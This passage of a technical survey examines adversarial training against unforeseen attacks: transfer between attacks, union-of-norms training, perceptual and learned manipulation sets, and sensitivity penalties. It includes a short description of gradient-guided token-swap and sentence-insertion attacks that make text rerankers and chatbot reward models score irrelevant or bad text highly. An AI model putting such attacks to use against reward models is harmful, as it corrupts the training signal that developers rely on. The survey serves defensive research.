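| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
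| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

For the other four visible edits left out of the two-attack training, the retrained models differed by no more than 0.3 points. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a family of manipulations but poorly to homoglyphs.

The untrained model's results call for a more cautious reading, because visible edits had barely hurt that model and there was little robustness to transfer. Training on two attacks achieved half of full training's gain against added spaces and two thirds of its gain against both reordering and homoglyphs. The remaining gap for homoglyphs is large mostly because the untrained model was so weak against them. It still matters to the defender, since an attacker will pick whatever works best, and one homoglyph message in five got through. Homoglyphs also survived delivery when the researchers sent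 test messages between real phones, while the reordering codes did not. The retrained models' figures are probably also too high, because the researchers tested them on spam altered beforehand and did not search for those models' own weak points.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that training a malware detector against either of two attacks did not reliably make it robust to the other. The detector turns a program file into an image and classifies it with a small image network, which its developers update every month with new samples. PGD changes the pixels of that image. MalGuise edits the program itself, rerouting some of its function calls through added code that has no effect, so the malware still runs. MalGuise needs only the network's scores, not its parameters.

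PGD succeeded every time against the detector without adversarial training, and MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time. Training on MalGuise's edits lowered its success rate to 5.1%, or 3.2% in a more resource-intensive version, but PGD still succeeded every time. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against six versions trained on PGD. These rates varied by 7 to 14 percentage points from month to month, so none of the six is clearly better or worse than the detector without adversarial training.

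Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that PGD shifts every pixel slightly, whereas MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. The two linear classifiers differ in the same way, since one resists spread-out changes and the other concentrated ones. However, the result has a weakness in each direction. MalGuise had little success against the untrained detector, which left little room for PGD training to help. In the other direction, PGD succeeded every time, but a changed pixel pattern need not correspond to any working program, so an attacker may be unable to use it.

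The same experiments show how much robustness is lost when the defender is wrong only about the attacker's budget. The most robust detector trained on PGD at 2/255 missed 3.2% of PGD attacks at that budget and 75.9% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 reduced the miss rate at 8/255 to 12.1%, but that detector caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 70.3% for the one without adversarial training.

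Robustness can also transfer in only one direction. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested models that score text. A reranker scores passages for a search engine, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. One attack swaps tokens (words or pieces of words), using gradients to choose the swaps, until an irrelevant passage or a bad answer gets the highest score. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up.

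Almost every swap attack succeeds if the attacker may make up to 512 edits, so Tamber and colleagues also count how many edits it takes on average, with a failed attack counting as 512:

| Model and training | Edits needed by the swap attack | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker, no adversarial training | 62 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, trained on swaps | 178 | 21.8% |
| Reranker, trained on insertions | 52 | 0.2% |
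| Reward model, no adversarial training | 94 | 2.33% |
| Reward model, trained on swaps | 258 | 2.04% |
| Reward model, trained on insertions | 142 | 0.03% |

For the reranker, neither kind of training helped against the other attack, and training on insertions made swaps slightly easier. For the reward model, training on insertions helped considerably against swaps, while training on swaps did little against insertions. How much robustness transfers therefore depends on the model too, so a defender can't predict it just from how similar two attacks look.

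### Failures inside a single ball

A classifier can fail against a new attack even when the manipulation set used in training was wide enough to include it. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested five detectors of faked faces with three attacks: FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequencies. All three had the same ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. When the detectors were trained on two of the attacks, the third succeeded 30% to 36% of the time, compared with an average of about 1% when they were trained on all three.

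Detectors trained only on PGD examples resisted PGD almost perfectly, but FGSM, which is normally a weaker attack, fooled them between 7% and 43% of the time. If training had lowered the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations, the detectors would have resisted FGSM too.

The training procedure probably explains this. Serrano and colleagues made the altered images beforehand and mixed them into the training data, rather than running a new search at each training step, so a detector could lower its loss by learning to recognise the traces of a particular attack. They also generated the test images using the original detectors, which makes the 1% figure optimistic. A proper inner maximisation might fix the training problem, but a wider manipulation set would not.

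### A set drawn too wide

Enlarging S(x) to guard against unknown manipulations fails if S(x) becomes too large. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, half the brightness scale, the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so the classifier cannot learn to tell the classes apart.

At a budget of 0.5, the grey image belongs to S(x) for every x, so the inner maximum is never lower than the loss on grey. With ten equally common classes, the average cross-entropy on grey is at least ln 10, whatever probabilities the classifier assigns to it. A classifier that ignores its input and gives every class the same probability achieves exactly this loss, so it is an optimal solution to the min-max problem. Larger networks avoided this collapse in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, but at this budget no network of any size can achieve a lower average worst-case loss.

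For some images, the ℓ∞ balls overlap at much smaller budgets. The balls around two images overlap once the budget reaches half of the largest difference between matching pixels. If two low-contrast photographs have all their pixel values between 0.3 and 0.7, matching pixels differ by at most 0.4, so the balls overlap at a budget of 0.2. If the photographs belong to different classes, training then requires the classifier to give two different labels to any image that lies in both balls.

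Even where the balls do not overlap, a single ball can contain images that people would label differently. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. Ordinary adversarial examples instead exploit a classifier that is too sensitive. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no ordinary adversarial examples, but it misses every change in the true label.

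Jacobsen and colleagues give a less extreme case with MNIST digits. A classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit is very robust under an ℓ∞ budget, because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white and rounding removes small changes. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below the rounding threshold. A person then sees a 4, but the rounded image is the same as before, so the classifier's output doesn't change.

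Tramèr and colleagues describe the dilemma using ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If the training budget is below ε*(x), the classifier may still react to larger changes that are harmless. If it is above ε*(x), the classifier is trained to give a wrong answer for at least one image. In their example, which uses an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, a change that replaces the bird with a pineapple has the same ℓ2 length as random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible, so any ℓ2 ball around the photograph that contains the noisy image also contains the pineapple. Because ε*(x) differs between images, a single budget can also be too small for one and too large for another.

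To measure how often this happens, the researchers searched the MNIST training set for the nearest digit of a different class to each original digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the original to resemble that digit as closely as the budget allowed. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Made automatically | Made by hand |
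|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

When the limit was on the number of changed pixels instead, the automatic attack succeeded 55% of the time, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues had used for MNIST, robust networks agreed with the new human label on fewer than 5% of the images from successful attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust networks disagreed with people more often, and that even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended networks.

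The evidence comes almost entirely from MNIST, which the researchers chose because it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood such large changes. The problem is smaller at the usual budget of 8/255 on colour photographs, but it would grow if a developer kept raising the budget to guard against unknown attacks. Even a budget of 0.4 per pixel excludes many harmless changes, such as shifting a sharp black-and-white digit by one pixel. Raising the budget therefore admits images whose correct label has changed, without covering the manipulations the developer was worried about.

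### What the defender loses

Guessing S(x) wrongly costs the defender three things that min-max training otherwise provides.

1. **The guarantee.** A small worst-case loss still covers any manipulation that happens to lie inside S(x), but the overlap with the attacker's real set can be slight. The largest ℓ1 ball that fits inside an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 has a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. The ℓ1 budget in the tests by Scionis and colleagues was 12, nearly 400 times as large.

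2. **The training signal.** Each training step lowers the loss on the manipulation that the search found, and this can raise the loss on others. Take a linear classifier with w = (1, 0.5) and the same input (1, 0.6). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.9, the worst input is (0.1, −0.3), so a training step raises the first weight and lowers the second. With an ℓ1 budget of 1.2, the worst input is (−0.2, 0.6), so the step lowers the first weight and raises the second. The two steps point in exactly opposite directions.

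3. **The test.** The developer now has to guess which attack to compare networks with. Judged by their ℓ∞ scores, the best of Kang and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained networks is the one with a budget of 16, which does worse against the six unforeseen attacks than the network with a budget of 4. Testing on a list of other attacks would reveal this, but the ranking then depends on the list. Removing JPEG from the later benchmark, for example, is enough to erase the lead of ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training.

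## Training against several manipulation sets or a wider one

A developer who suspects that a single manipulation set is too narrow can use a larger one in the same min-max formula. This can matter even if the attacker uses only manipulations within ℓp balls. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks from RobustBench under several norms. Their accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the most damaging norm than under ℓ∞ attacks.

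### Average and maximum over a list of sets

Suppose the developer can list k sets, S₁ to Sₖ, that the attacker might use. For a given example, let Mᵢ be the highest loss that any change in Sᵢ can cause. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied two objectives:

average: minimise E[(M₁ + … + Mₖ) / k]

maximum: minimise E[max(M₁, …, Mₖ)]

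A developer training against k manipulation sets can minimize either the average or the maximum of the highest losses found in each set. Both need k searches per example, but with the average the developer trains on all k results, and with the maximum only on the one with the highest loss. Minimizing the maximum is the ordinary min-max problem for the union of the sets. Minimizing the average assumes a weaker attacker, who picks a set at random and then searches it thoroughly.

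The maximum and average objectives can move a classifier in opposite directions. For the linear classifier w = (1, 0.5) and the input (1, 0.6) from the previous section, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.9 lowers the margin to −0.05, which is a misclassification, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 1.2 lowers it to 0.1. The maximum objective trains on the ℓ∞ input, which corrects the error. The average objective trains on both inputs, but the ℓ1 input has the larger gradient and determines the direction of the step, which makes the ℓ∞ error worse.

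### Kinds of robustness that conflict

In this example, no choice of weights withstands both attacks. With weights (1, b), where b is between 0 and 1, the worst margin is 0.1 − 0.3b under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.6b − 0.2 under the ℓ1 attack. The first is positive only if b is below 1/3, and the second only if b is above 1/3. The classifier can withstand either attack alone, with b = 0 for ℓ∞ and b = 1 for ℓ1.

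Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some tasks no classifier, however flexible, can avoid this. A simplified version of their task has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The first input value equals y. Each of the other 10,000 values is random noise with mean 0.05y and standard deviation 1.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the mean of every noisy value from 0.05y to −0.05y but cannot flip the first value, so a classifier that reads only the first value never fails against this attacker. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the first value but can move the sum of the others by at most 2. That sum is typically about 500 from zero, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds up the noisy values almost never fails against this attacker.

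The attacker may now choose either manipulation. If y = +1, the attacker shifts the noisy values, and if y = −1, the attacker flips the first value. Both cases leave a first value of +1 and noise centred on −0.05. The altered inputs from the two classes look exactly alike, so any classifier gets at least half of them wrong. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of manipulations mutually exclusive perturbations.

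The conflict is milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes together, and against ℓ∞ changes and spatial transformations together. Error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for networks trained against each attack alone. The proof does not make this loss inevitable, because it applies to an artificial task in which the attacks erase the information about the label. People still recognise a photograph after either kind of small change, so a classifier that withstands both must exist.

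Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, prove a weaker conflict between ℓp changes and colour changes. A classifier needs a short input gradient to resist small ℓp changes, and one perpendicular to every direction in which colours can shift to resist colour changes. It must also still respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. Suppose this last requirement means that the gradient g must satisfy g·(3, 4) ≥ 10, and that colour changes move the input along the first axis. The shortest such gradient is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. The shortest one perpendicular to the colour direction is (0, 2.5), with length 2.5, so colour invariance makes the classifier 25% more sensitive to ℓ2 changes. The proof covers only small budgets.

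Xie and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, show a much larger effect. RAMP, an earlier method for unions of ℓp balls, had 25.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but only 2.9% under a colour attack. Xie and colleagues' method groups the known attacks by their frequency spectra. A small network predicts the group from the image, and the main network uses filters trained for that group. This method had 13.6% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 37.4% under the colour attack. The result is more balanced, but union accuracy still cannot exceed 13.6%, and the developer has to supply examples of every attack type during training.

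### Choosing the norm at every step

If every search found the true maximum, the maximum objective would need no improvement. Maini, Wong and Kolter argue in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that separate searches are short-sighted, because each one knows only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs one search for all the norms:

```
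δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    g ← ∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y)
    for each norm p on the list:
        δp ← δ plus the fastest step for norm p
        δp ← the point of the ℓp ball nearest to δp
    δ ← the δp with the highest loss
return δ
```

The search can take an ℓ1 step that changes a few pixels, then an ℓ∞ step that changes all of them, and it always ends inside one of the balls. With three norms, each step needs one gradient and three evaluations of the loss. The average and maximum methods need three times as many gradients for the same number of steps.

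Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks for budgets of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1), and MNIST networks for budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10. They tested each on 1,000 images, using many attacks with ten restarts. The middle columns are for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union, CIFAR-10 | Union, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 3.7% |
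| Maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, MSD had three times the union accuracy of ℓ∞ training, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 2.7 points lower. MSD's union accuracy is only one point below its own ℓ∞ accuracy, so for nearly every image on which any attack fooled it, an ℓ∞ change was enough.

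The average objective gave better results than the maximum on CIFAR-10 but worse results on MNIST. The maximum is the right objective for union accuracy, so its poor result on CIFAR-10 suggests that the searches were weak. On MNIST the cause was gradient masking, which Tramèr and Boneh had also found there. Nearly all the MNIST networks that Maini and colleagues trained with the average and maximum objectives kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, and a gradient-free attack caused most of the further drop. To get the results in the table, they had to widen the ℓ1 ball to 12 for the average and add ℓ1 restarts for the maximum. Even so, only 10% of the settings they tried for the maximum gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

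### One attack per batch

Searching only one set for each batch takes less compute than searching them all. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws a norm at random for each batch, so a training step takes no more compute than it does with a single norm. However, this method doesn't compare the norms, and some batches use an attack that the network already withstands.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, reduce this waste by sampling each batch's attack norm in proportion to the network's current error under that norm. If the network fails on 60% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 40% under ℓ∞ attacks, 60% of the next batches use ℓ1. They leave out ℓ2, arguing that a classifier robust to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks is largely robust to attacks in the norms between them.

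A linear classifier that withstands an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ1 budget of 12 also withstands any ℓ2 change up to 0.6, which is more than the usual budget of 0.5. If the classifier has weight vector w and margin m, the first two budgets imply 0.03‖w‖₁ < m and 12‖w‖∞ < m, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. Since ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, multiplying the two inequalities gives 0.36‖w‖₂² < m², or 0.6‖w‖₂ < m. Neural networks are not linear, so for them this result is only a guide.

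In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 experiments, sampling norms by error did better than sampling them uniformly and took about the same compute. A network already robust to one norm needed only three epochs of this training to become competitive with networks trained for the union from the start. Starting from an ℓ∞-robust network worked best, while starting from an ordinary network gave much worse results on both clean and altered images.

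### Union results from 2025 and 2026

Progress since MSD has been modest on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a router to choose among several expert networks for each input. Its union accuracy over the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. It also had the highest accuracy of the methods compared under each norm separately.

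Some published "union" figures are averages of a network's accuracies under each attack. *Generalist++* (2025) lists 55.67% for a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, which is the average of its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks (46.24%) and ℓ2 attacks (65.09%). Its union accuracy cannot be higher than 46.24%, because union accuracy counts only the inputs classified correctly under both attacks. The 60.68% listed for a larger network is also an average, and that network's union accuracy cannot be higher than 53.29%.

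### Attacks outside the list

Training on more norms does not necessarily help against unforeseen manipulations. Kang and colleagues trained networks on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes with the maximum objective. This took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best score against their six unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together gave worse results than training on ℓ1 alone.

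*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) introduces a method that trains a second network, the noise generator, to add noise to the training images. The developer updates the classifier on these noisy images and measures its loss on adversarial examples from a randomly chosen norm. The developer then adjusts the generator's parameters in the direction that would have lowered that loss. A further penalty keeps the classifier's outputs similar on the clean, noisy and adversarial versions of an image.

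Kaufmann and colleagues report that the noise generator raised average accuracy under unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10 from 21.4%, for the best ℓp-trained network, to 51.1%. Their own tables contradict that baseline:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, listed with a budget of 2 | 95.5% | 21.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, budget of 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
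| ℓ∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Noise generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255, with 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |

The network that scored 21.4% has almost the same clean accuracy as an ordinary network (95.8%), so it can hardly have trained against twice the budget of the network that scored 45.8%. The listed budget is probably a mistake. The true gain over ℓp training is between 5 and 11 points. PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar pictures, comes close to the generator without using a second norm. Ordinary ℓ∞ training with far more data matches it.

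The generator also doesn't remove the conflict between ℓp and colour changes. When Xie and colleagues used it to train on both, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 30.3% under the colour attack and 4.7% under the ℓ∞ attack. Like the other union methods, it needs a list of attacks and a budget for each one.

### An unknown budget

When a developer knows the norm but not the budget, the possible manipulation sets are nested balls whose size varies continuously with the budget. Training on the largest ball covers every smaller budget but also lowers clean accuracy. The developer can instead draw a new budget at random for each search, which leads to a compromise between the extremes.

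Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, try to avoid the compromise by giving the network the budget ε as an extra input. A small added network turns ε into a list of sine and cosine values and uses them to compute two numbers, Γ and B, for each channel of the main network's internal features. The channel's value F then becomes (1 + Γ)F + B. The learned multiplier 1 + Γ falls slightly as ε rises, which damps the features at larger budgets. The added network increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. During training, the developer draws ε from a list of budgets, including zero, and supplies it to both the search and the network.

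These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small standard network, under 20-step PGD. The column headings give the attacker's budget in brightness levels out of 255:

| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 69.8% |
| Trained at random budgets | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% | 71.2% |
| Hou and Liu, given the true budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 74.7% |
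| Hou and Liu, always given 8 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 73.1% |
| Hou and Liu, always given 0 | 93.9% | 86.6% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 11.7% | 62.3% |

To get the best average, the developer must know whether and how strongly the attacker has altered each image. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the method still needs this budget as an input and leave estimating it to future work. A developer who cannot estimate it would have to supply the largest budget every time, which gives the 73.1%.

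Stronger attacks remove most of the advantage. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Hou and Liu report 25.3% accuracy for their network and 31.3% for the specialist trained at that budget, although they write that their network matches or beats the best specialist at every budget under both AutoAttack and PGD. With a larger network, the gap widens to 24.5% against 37.5%. The larger network's accuracy at 8/255 is 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the specialist's is less than 8 points lower, so PGD was probably too weak an attack to test the new design properly. Averaged over the four non-zero budgets under AutoAttack, the smaller version scores 59.5% even when given the true budget, about the same as the 59.4% scored by an ordinary network trained at 4/255.

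### A set based on human perception

The remedies so far extend a list. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the list with one broad set, meant to contain every change that people would barely notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define it with a distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). To compute it, the developer runs both images through an image classifier and records the activity of its internal layers. After rescaling each layer, they join all the values into one long vector φ(x). The set is then

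S(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε}

The internal layers respond to edges, textures and shapes, so a slight warp that changes many pixels may change φ very little. φ can come from a separate classifier or from the one being trained.

The inner search is harder than for a ball of pixel changes, because no simple formula gives the nearest point of this set. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace the projection with a penalty and maximise

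L(θ, x′, y) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

The search starts with a small λ so that it can move outside the set, then increases λ to bring it back. Suppose ε is 0.5, and the search can reach a loss of 2.0 at distance 0.6 or a loss of 1.5 at distance 0.5. With λ = 1, the more distant image scores higher after the penalty, 1.9 against 1.5. With λ = 10, it scores only 1.0, so the search returns to the set.

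Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method against ℓ2, ℓ∞, warping, recolouring and JPEG changes. The network had not trained on any of them, yet its accuracy against the union of the five was more than double that of the next best network. This is the strongest evidence for training against a single broad set, since the norms and the colour attack conflict when a developer trains on them directly.

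The improvement was much smaller on attacks that other researchers designed. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 26.2% for perceptual training. They give 22.6% for the best ℓp-trained network in the text but 25.0% in the detailed table, so the gain is either 3.6 or 1.2 points. Perceptual training had higher clean accuracy, 75.0% against 71.6% for the ℓ2-trained network in that table.

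A likely reason is that the benchmark's attacks are easy to see. Coloured polygons and snowflakes don't change the correct label, but they alter the picture far more than a set of barely noticeable changes allows. Raising ε enough to include them would also include images where the object itself has changed.

The distance itself may also be unreliable. LPIPS uses a neural network, and adversarial examples exist because small changes can have a large effect inside such networks. An image that looks unchanged to people may therefore lie far from x in LPIPS, in which case the developer never trains on it. An image that people would label differently may also lie close to x. The inner search looks for extreme points, so it may find such errors even if they are rare.

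Laidlaw and colleagues answer with a study in which LPIPS correlated well with how noticeable people found adversarial changes. They conclude that their set "closely approximates" the set of all imperceptible changes that fool a classifier. When φ comes from the classifier being trained, adversarial training may also make the distance itself harder to fool. Neither reply is conclusive, because a good correlation on the images in a study does not rule out exceptions that a new attack could find. The results on unseen attacks are better evidence, but they support the method only for subtle changes.

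The developer does not have to name an attack type here, but must assume that the attacker wants to avoid notice and must have a trained network whose features match human perception for this kind of input. Text and malware have no equally established distance.

### A set learned from examples

Sometimes the developer has examples of a manipulation but no formula for it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the set from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. They train a generator g that takes an image and a list of hidden settings z and outputs an altered image. The manipulation set is

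S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

This has the same form as the warping and fog attacks in ImageNet-UA, but the computer learns the function from data, so nobody has to program it.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which also contains an encoder and a prior network. The encoder takes both x and x̃ and outputs a range of settings that could explain the change. The prior network takes only x and outputs a range of settings that are plausible for that image. Training lowers the error between g(z, x) and x̃ and penalises any difference between the two ranges. After training, the developer discards the encoder and measures ‖z‖ from the centre of the prior network's range.

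Wong and Kolter prove that good training gives the set two properties. The first, the necessary subset property, is that S(x) contains a close match for each real altered image. Suppose the average squared error over the encoder's range is 0.09, and a region holds 90% of that range. If every setting in the region had an error above 0.1, the average would exceed 0.09, so at least one setting there has an error of 0.1 or less. The penalty on the difference between the ranges keeps this region near the prior's centre, so a moderate ε includes it.

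The second, the sufficient likelihood property, is that settings drawn at random from the allowed region give real alterations a reasonably high probability. This matters to developers who want to use random draws as extra training data without searching for the worst case.

The developer can measure both errors on pairs held out from training. Wong and Kolter did so for three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Error of the best match | Average error of random draws |
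|---|---|---|
| Rotating, shifting and skewing MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting of photographed scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

In the corruption experiments, adversarial training on the learned set improved accuracy on ordinary corruptions, including kinds that were not in the pairs. It also made the classifiers more robust to the worst corruptions that the generator could produce, though an attacker with another way of corrupting images is not limited to those.

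Neither property excludes harmful members from S(x), which may contain a close match for every real alteration and also images with a different true label. The second property limits the error of an average draw, but the inner search is for the worst one. Wong and Kolter note that autoencoders of this kind usually leave a gap between the encoder's range and the true one, so training may never reach the limits at which the error in the proof falls to zero.

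The main restriction is that the developer needs pairs of examples that differ by the manipulation. A developer can photograph one scene under several lamps, or match a spam message with the edited version that got past the filter. Wong and Kolter mention an earlier method that learns without pairs, by training an image generator to separate out real-world variation, but object that it is unclear what the resulting set contains. With pairs, the developer knows which manipulation the set describes, but someone must already have carried it out, and both versions must be available.

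## Penalising sensitivity and updating after a new attack

A developer with neither a formula for a future attack nor examples of it can still control how strongly the classifier reacts to known manipulations. Suppose two classifiers label the same image correctly. Under the worst ℓ2 change, the true class's lead over the runner-up falls from 10 points to 3 in classifier A and from 4 points to 3 in classifier B. The final leads are equal, so the worst-case losses are about the same and adversarial training favours neither classifier. Now suppose a warp lowers each lead by twice as much as the ℓ2 change did. A's lead falls to −4, so it misclassifies the image, while B's falls only to 2.

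Several methods add a penalty to the training loss that favours classifiers like B. This relies on the assumption that an unforeseen attack changes the scores roughly in proportion to how much the known attack changes them. If the warp instead lowered both leads by 5 points, A would still be right but B would be wrong.

### Three penalties

Let h(x) be the list of scores (logits) that the classifier gives to the classes, and p(x) the probabilities it computes from them.

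Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES to balance clean accuracy against robustness to a known attack. They split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and the boundary error is the share that it gets right until an attacker alters them. For the best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the measured figures are 6.3% and 20.0%. TRADES has a separate loss term for each part. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives, the loss on one example is

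L(θ, x, y) + β · max { KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)) : x′ ∈ S(x) }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. It is the sum of each probability in p(x′) times the logarithm of its ratio to the matching one in p(x). If p(x) is (0.9, 0.1) and the attacker can change it to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is about 0.31. The clean loss is 0.11, so with β = 1 the total is 0.42. The search for x′ doesn't use the true label, because the search is only for the input whose probabilities differ most from those for x.

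Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, keep the usual adversarial loss and add a penalty on the distance between the scores of any two inputs in S(x):

max { L(θ, x′, y) : x′ ∈ S(x) } + λ · max { ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ : x′, x″ ∈ S(x) }

They call the average of the second maximum the variation, V(h, S), and the method variation regularisation. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measure the distance from the unaltered input instead, which they call adversarial ℓ2 regularisation:

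max { L(θ, x′, y) : x′ ∈ S(x) } + λ · max { ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ : x′ ∈ S(x) }

The "ℓ2" in this name refers to the distance between scores, so the penalty also works with manipulation sets that are not ℓ2 balls. The penalty requires searching for one altered input instead of two. The variation is at least this distance and at most twice it.

For a linear classifier with a single score w·x, both penalties are proportional to ‖w‖₁. With w = (2, −1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the attacker can move the score by up to 0.4‖w‖₁ = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in either direction, so the 2025 penalty is 1.2λ and the variation penalty is 2.4λ. Adversarial training also discourages a large ‖w‖₁, but unlike the penalties, which have the same strength at any margin, it does so only weakly once the worst margin is large, because the logistic loss is nearly flat there.

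### Bounds on the gap between attacks

Let S be the set that the developer trains on and T a larger set that contains it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove a bound on how much higher the worst-case loss over T can be. If h is the list of final scores, the bound is

loss over T − loss over S ≤ ρ · V(h, T)

where ρ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the scores move. For cross-entropy, ρ is at most √2. The proof is short. The worst input in T and the unaltered x both belong to T, so the distance between their scores is at most the variation, and their losses differ by at most ρ times that distance. The loss over S is at least the loss at x.

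The developer can't compute V(h, T), because T includes the unforeseen manipulations. The bound is usable only if small variation over S guarantees small variation over T. The researchers express this condition with an expansion function s, which must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every classifier the developer might train. It must also increase with its input and approach zero as its input approaches zero. If such a function exists, lowering V(h, S) lowers the bound on the gap.

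An expansion function exists for ℓp balls and a single linear score. With the earlier budgets, the ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by 0.9 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the ℓ1 attacker can move it by 1.2 times the largest absolute weight. The largest absolute weight is never more than the sum, so the ℓ1 attacker moves the score at most 4/3 as far as the ℓ∞ attacker. But no weights withstand both attacks for the earlier input (1, 0.6), so a limited gap between the attacks does not make the classifier robust.

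No expansion function exists if S contains only x and the developer places no restriction on the classifier. The variation over S is then always zero, but the variation over T can be anything. The same happens if S allows changes only to the left half of an image. A classifier that uses only the right half has no variation over S, and an attacker who alters the right half can change its scores by a large amount.

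The evidence for neural networks is only experimental. The 2022 team measured variation at 315 points during the training of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Doubling the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased variation by a factor of at most 1.72. For networks trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, adding ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 increased it by a factor of up to 16. Small variation on the known attack can therefore allow much larger variation on the new one, even between two ℓp balls. The team acknowledges that its bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

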